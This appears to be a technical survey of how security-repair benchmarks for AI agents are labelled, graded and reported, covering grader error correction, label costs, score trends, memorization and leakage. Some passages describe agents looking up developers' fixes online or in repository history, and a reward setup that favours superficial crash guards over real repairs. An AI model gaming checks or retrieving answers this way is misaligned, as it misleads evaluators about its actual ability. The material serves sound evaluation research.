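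Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Recent papers, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. The algebra is the same for a grader that runs code.

An imperfect grader can make the measured pass rate too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is too high when the true pass rate *p* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when *p* is above it. In the example above, this threshold is 97%, so almost every system scores higher than it should. With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30, the threshold is 75%, so the same grader overstates the pass rates of systems below 75% and understates those of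 systems above it.

The correction also makes the result less certain. Dividing by *s* − *f* = 0.38 multiplies any error in the pass rate by 2.6, and *s* and *f* are themselves estimates from a sample. Suppose the benchmark has 500 tasks, and reviewers estimated *s* from 100 correct answers and *f* from 100 wrong ones. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 points on the raw 90% pass rate to about 10 points on the corrected 79%.

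Reviewers can often get a better estimate by checking the system's own answers. In the table, 86% of the accepted answers and 16% of the rejected ones are correct. If reviewers found those shares in samples of 100 each, the estimated share of correct answers would be 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.79, with a margin of about 6 points. This calculation doesn't use *s* or *f*, so reviewers don't have to assume that error rates measured on another system apply to this one.

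### When the grader's errors differ between systems

That assumption is often wrong. PatchBench makes it possible to calculate *f* for each agent, because Shen and colleagues report both how often a patch stopped the recorded PoC and how often it passed all their checks. If the full set of checks counts as the truth, *s* is 1, since every patch that passes them all also stops the PoC. The chance that the PoC check accepts a wrong patch is the share of patches that pass only the PoC check, divided by the share that are wrong:

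```
f = (PoC rate − solved rate) / (1 − solved rate)
```

| Agent | Stopped the PoC | Solved | *f* | "Corrected" rate if *f* were 0.60 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 0.93 | 93% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 0.93 | 91% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 0.52 | 31% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 0.24 | −34% |

Across all 11 agents, *f* ranges from 0.24 to 0.96. Codex's wrong patches still nearly always stop the crash, but most of RoboDuck's don't. Using the same *f* for every agent therefore gives RoboDuck a negative success rate, which is impossible, and makes OpenHands with GPT-5 appear 60 points better than Buttercup, although Buttercup solved slightly more tasks.

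Applying the same correction to every system cannot fix a wrong ranking, because the corrected rate rises with the pass rate and the order stays the same. The correction only widens the gaps between systems, here by a factor of 2.5, which makes a wrong order look more convincing.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyses this problem for language-model graders. When the same correction is applied to two systems but the grader's error rates differ between them, the bias in the comparison grows in proportion to 1 / (*s* − *f*). In one simulation, *s* − *f* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Fiedler also compared two real models on biology questions. With one grader, *s* − *f* was 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. In one of the study's comparisons, the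 shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends estimating *s* − *f* for each model and giving a confidence interval for the difference between models. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Comparing two patching agents this way means checking accepted and rejected patches from both.

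Rankings have changed when builders improved real graders. UTBoost, by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, corrected the tests and log reading in SWE-bench, which changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. The top two systems on Verified had scored 55% and 54.2%, and the corrections left them tied at 53.6%. Stronger tests from Yu, Cao and colleagues changed the ranks of four of the top five systems on Verified. The rank correlation between the old and new order was 0.82 with their tests and 0.98 with UTBoost, where 1 means no change.

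Small differences in rank may mean little even with perfect labels. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that SWE-bench Verified can no longer rank its top entries. Rankings also depend on prompts, answer extraction and scoring, whose effects an audit of the labels alone would miss. When Berriche and colleagues standardised all three for eight cybersecurity benchmarks, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

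### What labels cost

The cheapest labels come from a keyword search through commit messages, which costs almost nothing once someone has written the script. The most expensive come from people who reproduce each bug by hand. For Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, five analysts spent 3,600 hours on 368 memory bugs in Linux software. They reproduced 353, at about ten hours each. (When Mei and colleagues cite this study, they give 368 as the number reproduced.)

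The first 1,600 hours produced 202 reproductions from the public reports and standard settings. Some of that time was spent comparing sources of information, so a team that only wanted the labels could have been faster. Debugging the failures took another 2,000 hours and added 151 reproductions, at about 13 hours each. In 74 of these cases, the obvious way of running the PoC didn't work, and in 68 of those, reports of similar bugs supplied the missing step.

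| Method | Reported cost | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A script and public commit histories | Near zero |
| Automatic rebuilding (ARVO) | Four weeks on a 192-core server for 6,138 vulnerabilities | 21 core-hours |
| AI agents (CVE-GENIE) | $2.77 per CVE entry, with 428 of 841 reproduced | $5.44, if the average covers every attempt |
| Reproduction by hand | 3,600 hours for 353 vulnerabilities | 10 hours |

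ARVO's 21 core-hours include the search for the fix commit and the failed attempts. At an assumed price of $0.05 per core-hour, they cost about $1. People also spend a few hours per season replacing downloads that no longer work. Anyone who uses the saved images avoids most of this work.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents built to reproduce vulnerabilities from their CVE entries. Other agents cost a similar amount to run. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports an average of $4.00 or $4.70 per Linux kernel bug, depending on the configuration and including failed attempts. The most expensive failure cost $31.30 and took five hours. *NICE* (2026), another reproduction system, prevents such cases by limiting each attempt to 400 model calls, 5 million tokens and $2.

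These prices exclude the human check that agent-built labels need. More than a third of the successes CVE-Factory reported failed such a check. At $100 per hour, half an hour of an expert's time costs $50, about ten times as much as the agent's work.

Using a label also takes time and money. Rebuilding a RootSink program with a new patch and replaying the input takes a median of 88 seconds, but the slowest 5% of rebuilds take more than 20 minutes. Running 11 agents on PatchBench's 213 tasks cost about $6,500, or $2.77 per attempt. Every later evaluation can reuse a label, so the cost of making it matters less when a benchmark will test more systems.

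### Choosing labels for a purpose

A large training set can consist mostly of labels from commits, because volume and variety matter and execution can't supply enough examples of some bugs. Wrong labels still do harm, as LineVul's false alarms show. Builders should start with the filters that take the least work, such as keeping only commits that change a single function. They can then audit the labels and record the cause of each error to decide which filter to add next. The training set should also share no projects with the test set. RootSink, for example, keeps each project entirely in one part of its split.

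A held-out test set needs better evidence because its errors directly affect the score. Replayed crashes are a good basis, and builders can select those with the strongest support. RootSink's recommended core contains 1,128 of its 1,954 reproduced crashes. It excludes every crash that the developers' fix doesn't stop by itself and every weakness type based only on a guess. For bugs that don't crash, builders can add a smaller set of cases with executable checks or expert review and report those scores separately.

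A safety-relevant capability test, which measures whether an AI system can do something dangerous, should be small enough for people to check every task. In these tests, a wrong rejection can be worse than a wrong pass because it hides a real ability. If a grader accepts half of the working exploits and rejects everything else, a system that succeeds on 20% of tasks scores 10%. Reviewers should therefore also read the rejected outputs. If they read a random 30 and find no working exploit, up to 10% of the rejected outputs could still work, and the report should include that upper limit.

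The following budget covers one set of each kind: 10,000 training labels, 300 test tasks and 100 capability tasks. It assumes that:

- an expert's hour costs $100, and checking one label or output takes half an hour, the pace at which Risse and colleagues checked functions;
- writing the search script takes 20 hours;
- rebuilding a test task takes 21 core-hours at $0.05 each;
- an agent's attempt at a capability task costs $5, 51% of attempts produce a candidate, as with CVE-GENIE, and 62.5% of candidates pass a human check, as with CVE-Factory.

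| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training set: search script | 20 hours | $2,000 |
| Training set: two raters check 100 labels | 100 hours | $10,000 |
| Test set: rebuild 300 tasks | 6,300 core-hours | $315 |
| Test set: two raters check 100 tasks | 100 hours | $10,000 |
| Capability test: agents build candidates | 314 attempts | $1,570 |
| Capability test: check 160 candidates, then recheck the 100 accepted | 130 hours | $13,000 |
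| Capability test: check one system's 100 outputs | 50 hours | $5,000 |
| Total | | $41,885 |

People's time accounts for 95% of the total, so cheaper computing or cheaper agents would save little. For the same money, experts could reproduce about 41 vulnerabilities by hand at ten hours each. The half hour per check is the least certain assumption, because tracing a crash to its root cause can take much longer. If each check took an hour, the total would be nearly $80,000. A team that can't afford this could use one rater for the training set, which would save $5,000 at half an hour per check but lose the measure of agreement between raters. Cutting the checks on the capability test would be riskier, because that set is the smallest and each wrong label changes its score by one percentage point.

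## What scores on these benchmarks say about AI systems

The best scores on CyberGym have roughly quadrupled since 2025, while its tasks have barely changed, so the labels can't account for much of that rise. The labels matter more when comparing today's best systems, whose scores are only a few points apart.

### CyberGym scores from 2025 to 2026

When Wang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, they tested 11 language models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on the full set, at 17.9%. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 22.0% on a random subset of 300 tasks.

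Most later figures come from the companies that built the systems. Anthropic ran its models once on each of the 1,507 tasks from Wang and colleagues. R&D World collected results from developers' documents, and Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* relays an OpenAI announcement. The highest figure, for Microsoft's MDASH system, comes from *CyberGym Benchmark*, a wiki page.

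| System | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 22.0% (300 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |
| MDASH | 88.45% |

Label errors are far too small to explain this rise. Removing the 89 passes that an audit traced to another bug and the 10 that lacked evidence lowers GLM-5.3's score only from 85.3% to 78.8%. Extra attempts can't explain it either, since the 11 models from 2025 together solved only 27.2% of the tasks.

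Anthropic has since moved from CyberGym to other tests. A likely reason is that CyberGym no longer separates the strongest models well. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic still included CyberGym in the system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers five other cybersecurity tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, covers four.

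ExploitBench, one of the replacements, is already saturated too, since OpenAI reports a score of 100% for its model Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test that leaves more room for improvement and uses real software and hardware without planted bugs. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

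### Why small differences near the top mean little

GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 by 1.8 points, or about 27 tasks. GLM-5.3's run had four times that many doubtful verdicts, counting the 89 wrong passes and 20 wrong rejections. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber benefited equally from such errors, the gap between them would remain after the errors were corrected. But a system that stops at the first crash will get more wrong passes than one that checks which bug it has triggered.

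The flawed tasks also make up a growing share of the tasks that systems still fail. GLM-5.3 failed 221 tasks, and 104 of them (47%) were among the 338 with inconsistent materials. Claude Sonnet 4 failed about 1,237 tasks in 2025, so the same 338 could have made up at most 27% of its failures. GPT-5.5 and MDASH differ by about 100 tasks. A system could gain that many mostly by solving tasks with a misleading description or an incomplete fix, and some of those gains would come from triggering a different bug.

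CyberGym scores are also weak evidence of other security skills. Endor Labs, a security company, tested whether Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code could fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. The resulting code passed the functional tests in 59.8% of tasks but the security tests in only 19.0%.

### What else moves a score while the labels stay fixed

**Reasoning effort and budget.** On the same 300 CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. CyberGym-E2E normally stops an agent after 90 minutes or $10. Under these limits, Claude Opus 4.6 found and repaired a bug in 37.9% of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 43.8%. Without a cap, Opus 4.6 reached 62.6%. When Opus 4.6 was given the crashing input and only had to write the patch, removing the cap raised its score by only 1.7 points, so the extra money mostly paid for finding the bug.

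A score achieved under a fixed price limit, such as $10, measures value for money, which is useful to a buyer. It can be misleading in a test of dangerous abilities, because a well-funded attacker can spend more.

**Attempts and agent software.** Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different agent programs. Each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks, but 18.4% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the four. Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can therefore double a score. Shi and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.1% to 41.2% by giving it a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, along with an explanation of what had gone wrong.

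Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when this happened in Claude Code, the tool passed the task to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Anthropic's API returned a refusal instead, and evaluators could count it as a failure or retry the request with Opus 4.8. A score for "Fable 5" can therefore reflect Fable 5 alone, both models, or Fable 5 with its refusals counted as failures.

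Faults in the test setup can lower an AI system's score. Le and colleagues found that Claude Code took far longer than the commands it ran. Before each shell command, it sent a safety check to a second model, which their setup couldn't reach. It waited about two minutes for each check, then ran the command anyway. Under a time limit, this delay would look like a lack of ability, especially on large projects that need many commands. Question-and-answer tests can fail in similar ways. Berriche and colleagues found that one security benchmark cut off each response at the first line break, before the model Qwen3.6 had given its answer. Removing that rule raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points.

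### Whether models remember the fixes

Most benchmark bugs are public, so the bug report and the fix may be in a model's training data. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's scores on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Model and benchmark | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% |
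| GPT-4.1, CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without a cost cap, CyberGym-E2E | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The two Claude models show no sign of memorization. The GPT results are less clear, because GPT-4.1's 5.6% is only 8 successes in 142 tasks. Its true advantage on older tasks could be from about zero to eight points, and eight points would be most of its score.

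This comparison no longer works for the newest models on CyberGym, because every vulnerability in the benchmark became public before their knowledge cutoffs. The most recent one became public in April 2025, while the cutoff is May 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1.

Shen and colleagues looked for memorization in the patches themselves. They measured how closely AI patches for SEC-bench's 300 tasks resemble the developers' own, using a score from 0 to 1:

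```
DiffBLEU = 0.3·W + 0.3·K + 0.2·S + 0.2·D
```

*W* is the overlap in short sequences of code tokens in the changed lines, and *K* is the same overlap with more weight on the language's keywords. *S* compares the structure of the surrounding code, and *D* compares how values flow between variables. The score treats added and removed lines separately, ignores comments, and replaces numbers and text strings with placeholders. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorized if it scores above 0.75.

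| Model | Model alone | Model in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

The models working alone received the vulnerable code and the sanitizer report. The agents could also read the whole repository, compile it and run the PoC.

The 0.75 threshold is good at identifying similar patches. Three security researchers compared 100 further patches with the developers' versions and considered every patch above the threshold substantially similar. But a model may write a similar patch without remembering the developers' version.

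Short fixes make this distinction important. The median fix in CyberGym changes seven lines, and many add a single check. In GraphicsMagick, an image toolkit, one function read five bytes from a data block without checking that the block was that long. The main change in the developers' fix was this line:

```
if (length >= 5) {
```

Anyone who understood the bug would probably write a very similar line in the same place. DiffBLEU also can't distinguish this line from `if (length >= 4)` because it replaces both numbers with the same placeholder, yet that version would still let the program read one byte too many.

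A model's patch would be better evidence of recall if it matched the developers' patch in details that the code doesn't determine, such as the exact wording of an error message or an unrelated edit from the same commit. DiffBLEU removes many of these details before it compares the patches. In Shen and colleagues' example from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check as the developers in the same place, but with a different error message and an extra change to a loop. One would expect these differences if Codex had worked out the fix itself, although they don't rule out recall.

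The higher figure for agents also has more than one possible explanation. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model produce what it has memorized. But an agent that can read more code and test its work should also reach the developers' solution more often by reasoning. Le and colleagues point to evidence against recall as the main explanation. If models mostly reproduced the original fixes, their patches should rarely fail the developers' tests, yet a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed them.

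The 25% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on near-copies. Memory could have influenced more patches than that, because a model could remember where the mistake was and write a different repair. Measuring the similarity of patches for bugs that developers fixed after the cutoff would help. If about 25% of those patches were just as close, recall would not be needed to explain the result.

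### Transplanted and rewritten tasks

PatchBench makes copying harder by changing the code around each bug:

1. Shen and colleagues reverse the developers' patch, which gives a change that puts the bug back.
2. They search the project's later history by bisection for the newest version that accepts this change. The program must compile, the PoC must cause the original sanitizer error, and the developers' patch must still stop it.
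3. They rewrite the code that the patch touches. They rename variables, swap operands, reorder blocks, change the form of loops and insert distracting code. A second tool makes a further change, such as moving a condition into a new function.
4. They repair by hand any rewrite that breaks the program, and adapt the reference fix to the new code.

Doing this to the pjsip bug might turn the faulty check into `if (value_size > remaining)` inside a new helper function. The 2022 fix would no longer apply, but a model that had memorized that the check omits the header could still solve the task quickly.

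On PatchBench, only 0.0% to 1.4% of patches from the three agents were above the similarity threshold, down from 25%. About 40% of the patches scored zero, meaning they changed entirely different places from the reference fix. The drop does not measure how much the agents had memorized, because PatchBench also selects bugs whose cause is far from the crash. A cleaner experiment would give an agent the same bugs in their original and rewritten forms and compare how many it solves in each.

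### What the agent receives

In October 2026, Le and colleagues published experiments in which they ran an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.0 on their set of 112 bugs and changed only the information available to it.

| Bugs | Added information | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C and C++ | Build and test instructions | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| 62 in Go | Build and test instructions | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
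| 25 in Rust | Build and test instructions | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| 62 in Go | The PoC as source code | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| 25 in C and C++ | The PoC as an input file | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Go and Rust projects nearly all build with the same standard commands, so the agent learned little from the instructions. Each C or C++ project has its own build procedure, and an agent that can't build the program can't test its patch. The 20-point gain represents only five bugs in a single run, but the explanation is plausible.

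A PoC written in Go shows which function to call and what should happen. With it, the agent stopped the PoC for 16 more bugs but passed the developer's test for only four more, so most of the gain came from meeting the check it could see. For the C and C++ bugs, the agent already had a sanitizer report, and at 92% there was little room for improvement, so the result doesn't prove that input files are useless.

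There is no single correct amount of information for a benchmark to give the AI system. A project's developers know how to build it, while an outside researcher may not. But two benchmarks that both "provide a PoC" can still measure different things.

An agent with web access can also sometimes find the answer online. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, Claude Code had web access and had to fix a bug in xz, a Go package for compressed data. After reading the description, it first fetched four web pages about the faulty function, the fourth of which was the developers' fix. The resulting patch passed both the PoC check and the developers' test.

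In another run, the bug description for bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous HTML, mentioned an earlier issue. The agent searched the repository's history for the issue's number and found a commit containing the change it needed. A human developer might sensibly do this too, but the result is stronger evidence of the agent's ability to search than of its ability to repair code.

An agent without a web search tool can still download pages from the command line, and an agent without the project's history can fetch it again, so blocking one route is not enough. Le and colleagues reduce the history to a single commit and recommend cutting off the network. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed blocked access at the network level. The agent must also have no access to the grader or its answers.

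### Bugs that nobody had labelled

When an AI system searches current software for new bugs, evaluators have no recorded answers to compare its findings with, so they have to label the findings afterwards. For memory errors, they usually start from a sanitizer report.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects from OSS-Fuzz. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and GPT-5 produced 56. Manual review reduced these to seven and 22 distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities, respectively. The two models had four vulnerabilities in common, so the 72 crashes revealed 25 in total.

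The CyberGym tests also exposed new bugs by accident. Of the 759 inputs that had crashed patched programs, 35 still crashed the newest versions. These crashes came from nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

A sanitizer report protects against bugs that a model has simply imagined, but it leaves several other questions open:

| Question | What would help to answer it |
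|---|---|
| Is this a new bug or another route to a known one? | Compare root causes, and check whether one fix stops both crashes |
| Can it happen in normal use? | Send the input through the real application instead of the fuzz target |
| Can an attacker do more than crash the program? | Build a working exploit, or show which memory the attacker controls |
| How serious is it? | Find out who uses the code, in what configuration, and what an attack would gain |

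The question about exploits matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A count of sanitizer reports would miss much of that difference. Answering these questions also takes people's time, which is why Anthropic's reviewers fell far behind its models.

A count of new bugs doesn't show what share of the bugs a system found, because nobody knows how many it missed. The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of the total. GPT-4.1 found 7 bugs and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. If the models had searched independently and every bug had been equally easy to find, the number within their reach would be 7 × 22 / 4 ≈ 39. The true number is probably higher, since both models tend to find the easy bugs. The estimate is also very uncertain because the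 overlap is so small.

Wang and colleagues suggest that CyberGym scores are a reliable guide to real-world ability, partly because GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on both the benchmark and the open search. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only two models.

### Execution results as training rewards

Developers can also use these checks to train models. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate attempts that passed. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many solutions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In both cases, the grader's mistakes affect what the model learns.

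Random mistakes do limited damage. If a grader accepts a fifth of all wrong patches, whatever they look like, correct patches still earn more reward on average. Most wrong passes on these benchmarks are not random, though, because a guard at the crash site reliably stops the recorded PoC. Suppose a model can choose between two approaches:

| Approach | Stops the recorded PoC | Is correct |
|---|---|---|
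| Add a guard at the crash site | 95% | 10% |
| Look for the root cause and repair it | 80% | 75% |

Rewarding a model only for stopping the proof of concept trains it to add a guard instead of making the real repair, and more training strengthens this tendency. The reward would favour the real repair if it also required correct behaviour.

Based on Le and colleagues' data, up to one third of the examples in a training set made from all of Claude Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches would be bad, since that share failed the developer's test. If leaks were possible, some of the remaining examples would train the model to look up the answer.

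Wrong rejections also affect what an agent learns in training. If a correct patch fails because the agent edited the same test file as the developers, training discourages the agent from writing tests. These effects are predictions from how training works, since the experiments measured patches and did not train a model on them. They are still a good reason to put more work into a grader used for training than into one used for a single evaluation.

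Training on one kind of task may also not carry over to another. Three models tuned for SWE-bench each solved 2% or less of CyberGym's tasks in 2025. They were fairly small, with 32 billion parameters, so their size may also have contributed to the low scores.

### What a report of a score should state

Le and colleagues propose a short checklist that covers the prompt, the tools, the source code, the oracle and the failures. With the other problems in this section added, a report that readers can rely on would state:

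- **The labels:** the benchmark's version, any tasks left out, and the error rate from an audit.
- **The meaning of a pass:** every check that an answer had to satisfy, with a separate result for each. For reproduction tasks, this includes the share of inputs that hit the target bug.
- **The system:** the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort, the limits on time and money, and the number of attempts behind each result.
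- **The information available:** the full prompt and every file the agent received. If the evaluators supplied a PoC or build instructions, they should also give the score without them.
- **Possible leaks:** what the agent could reach on the network, how much project history it had, and whether anyone searched its logs for copied fixes.
- **Dates:** the model's knowledge cutoff and the share of tasks that became public after it, with a separate score for those tasks if there are enough of them.
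- **Attempts without a proper result:** the number of refusals, switches to another model, timeouts and setup failures, and how each affected the score.
- **Uncertainty:** a margin of error, and for a comparison of two systems, the number of tasks that only one of them solved.
- **New discoveries:** separate counts of crashes, distinct bugs after review, bugs that the maintainers confirmed, and bugs with a working exploit.
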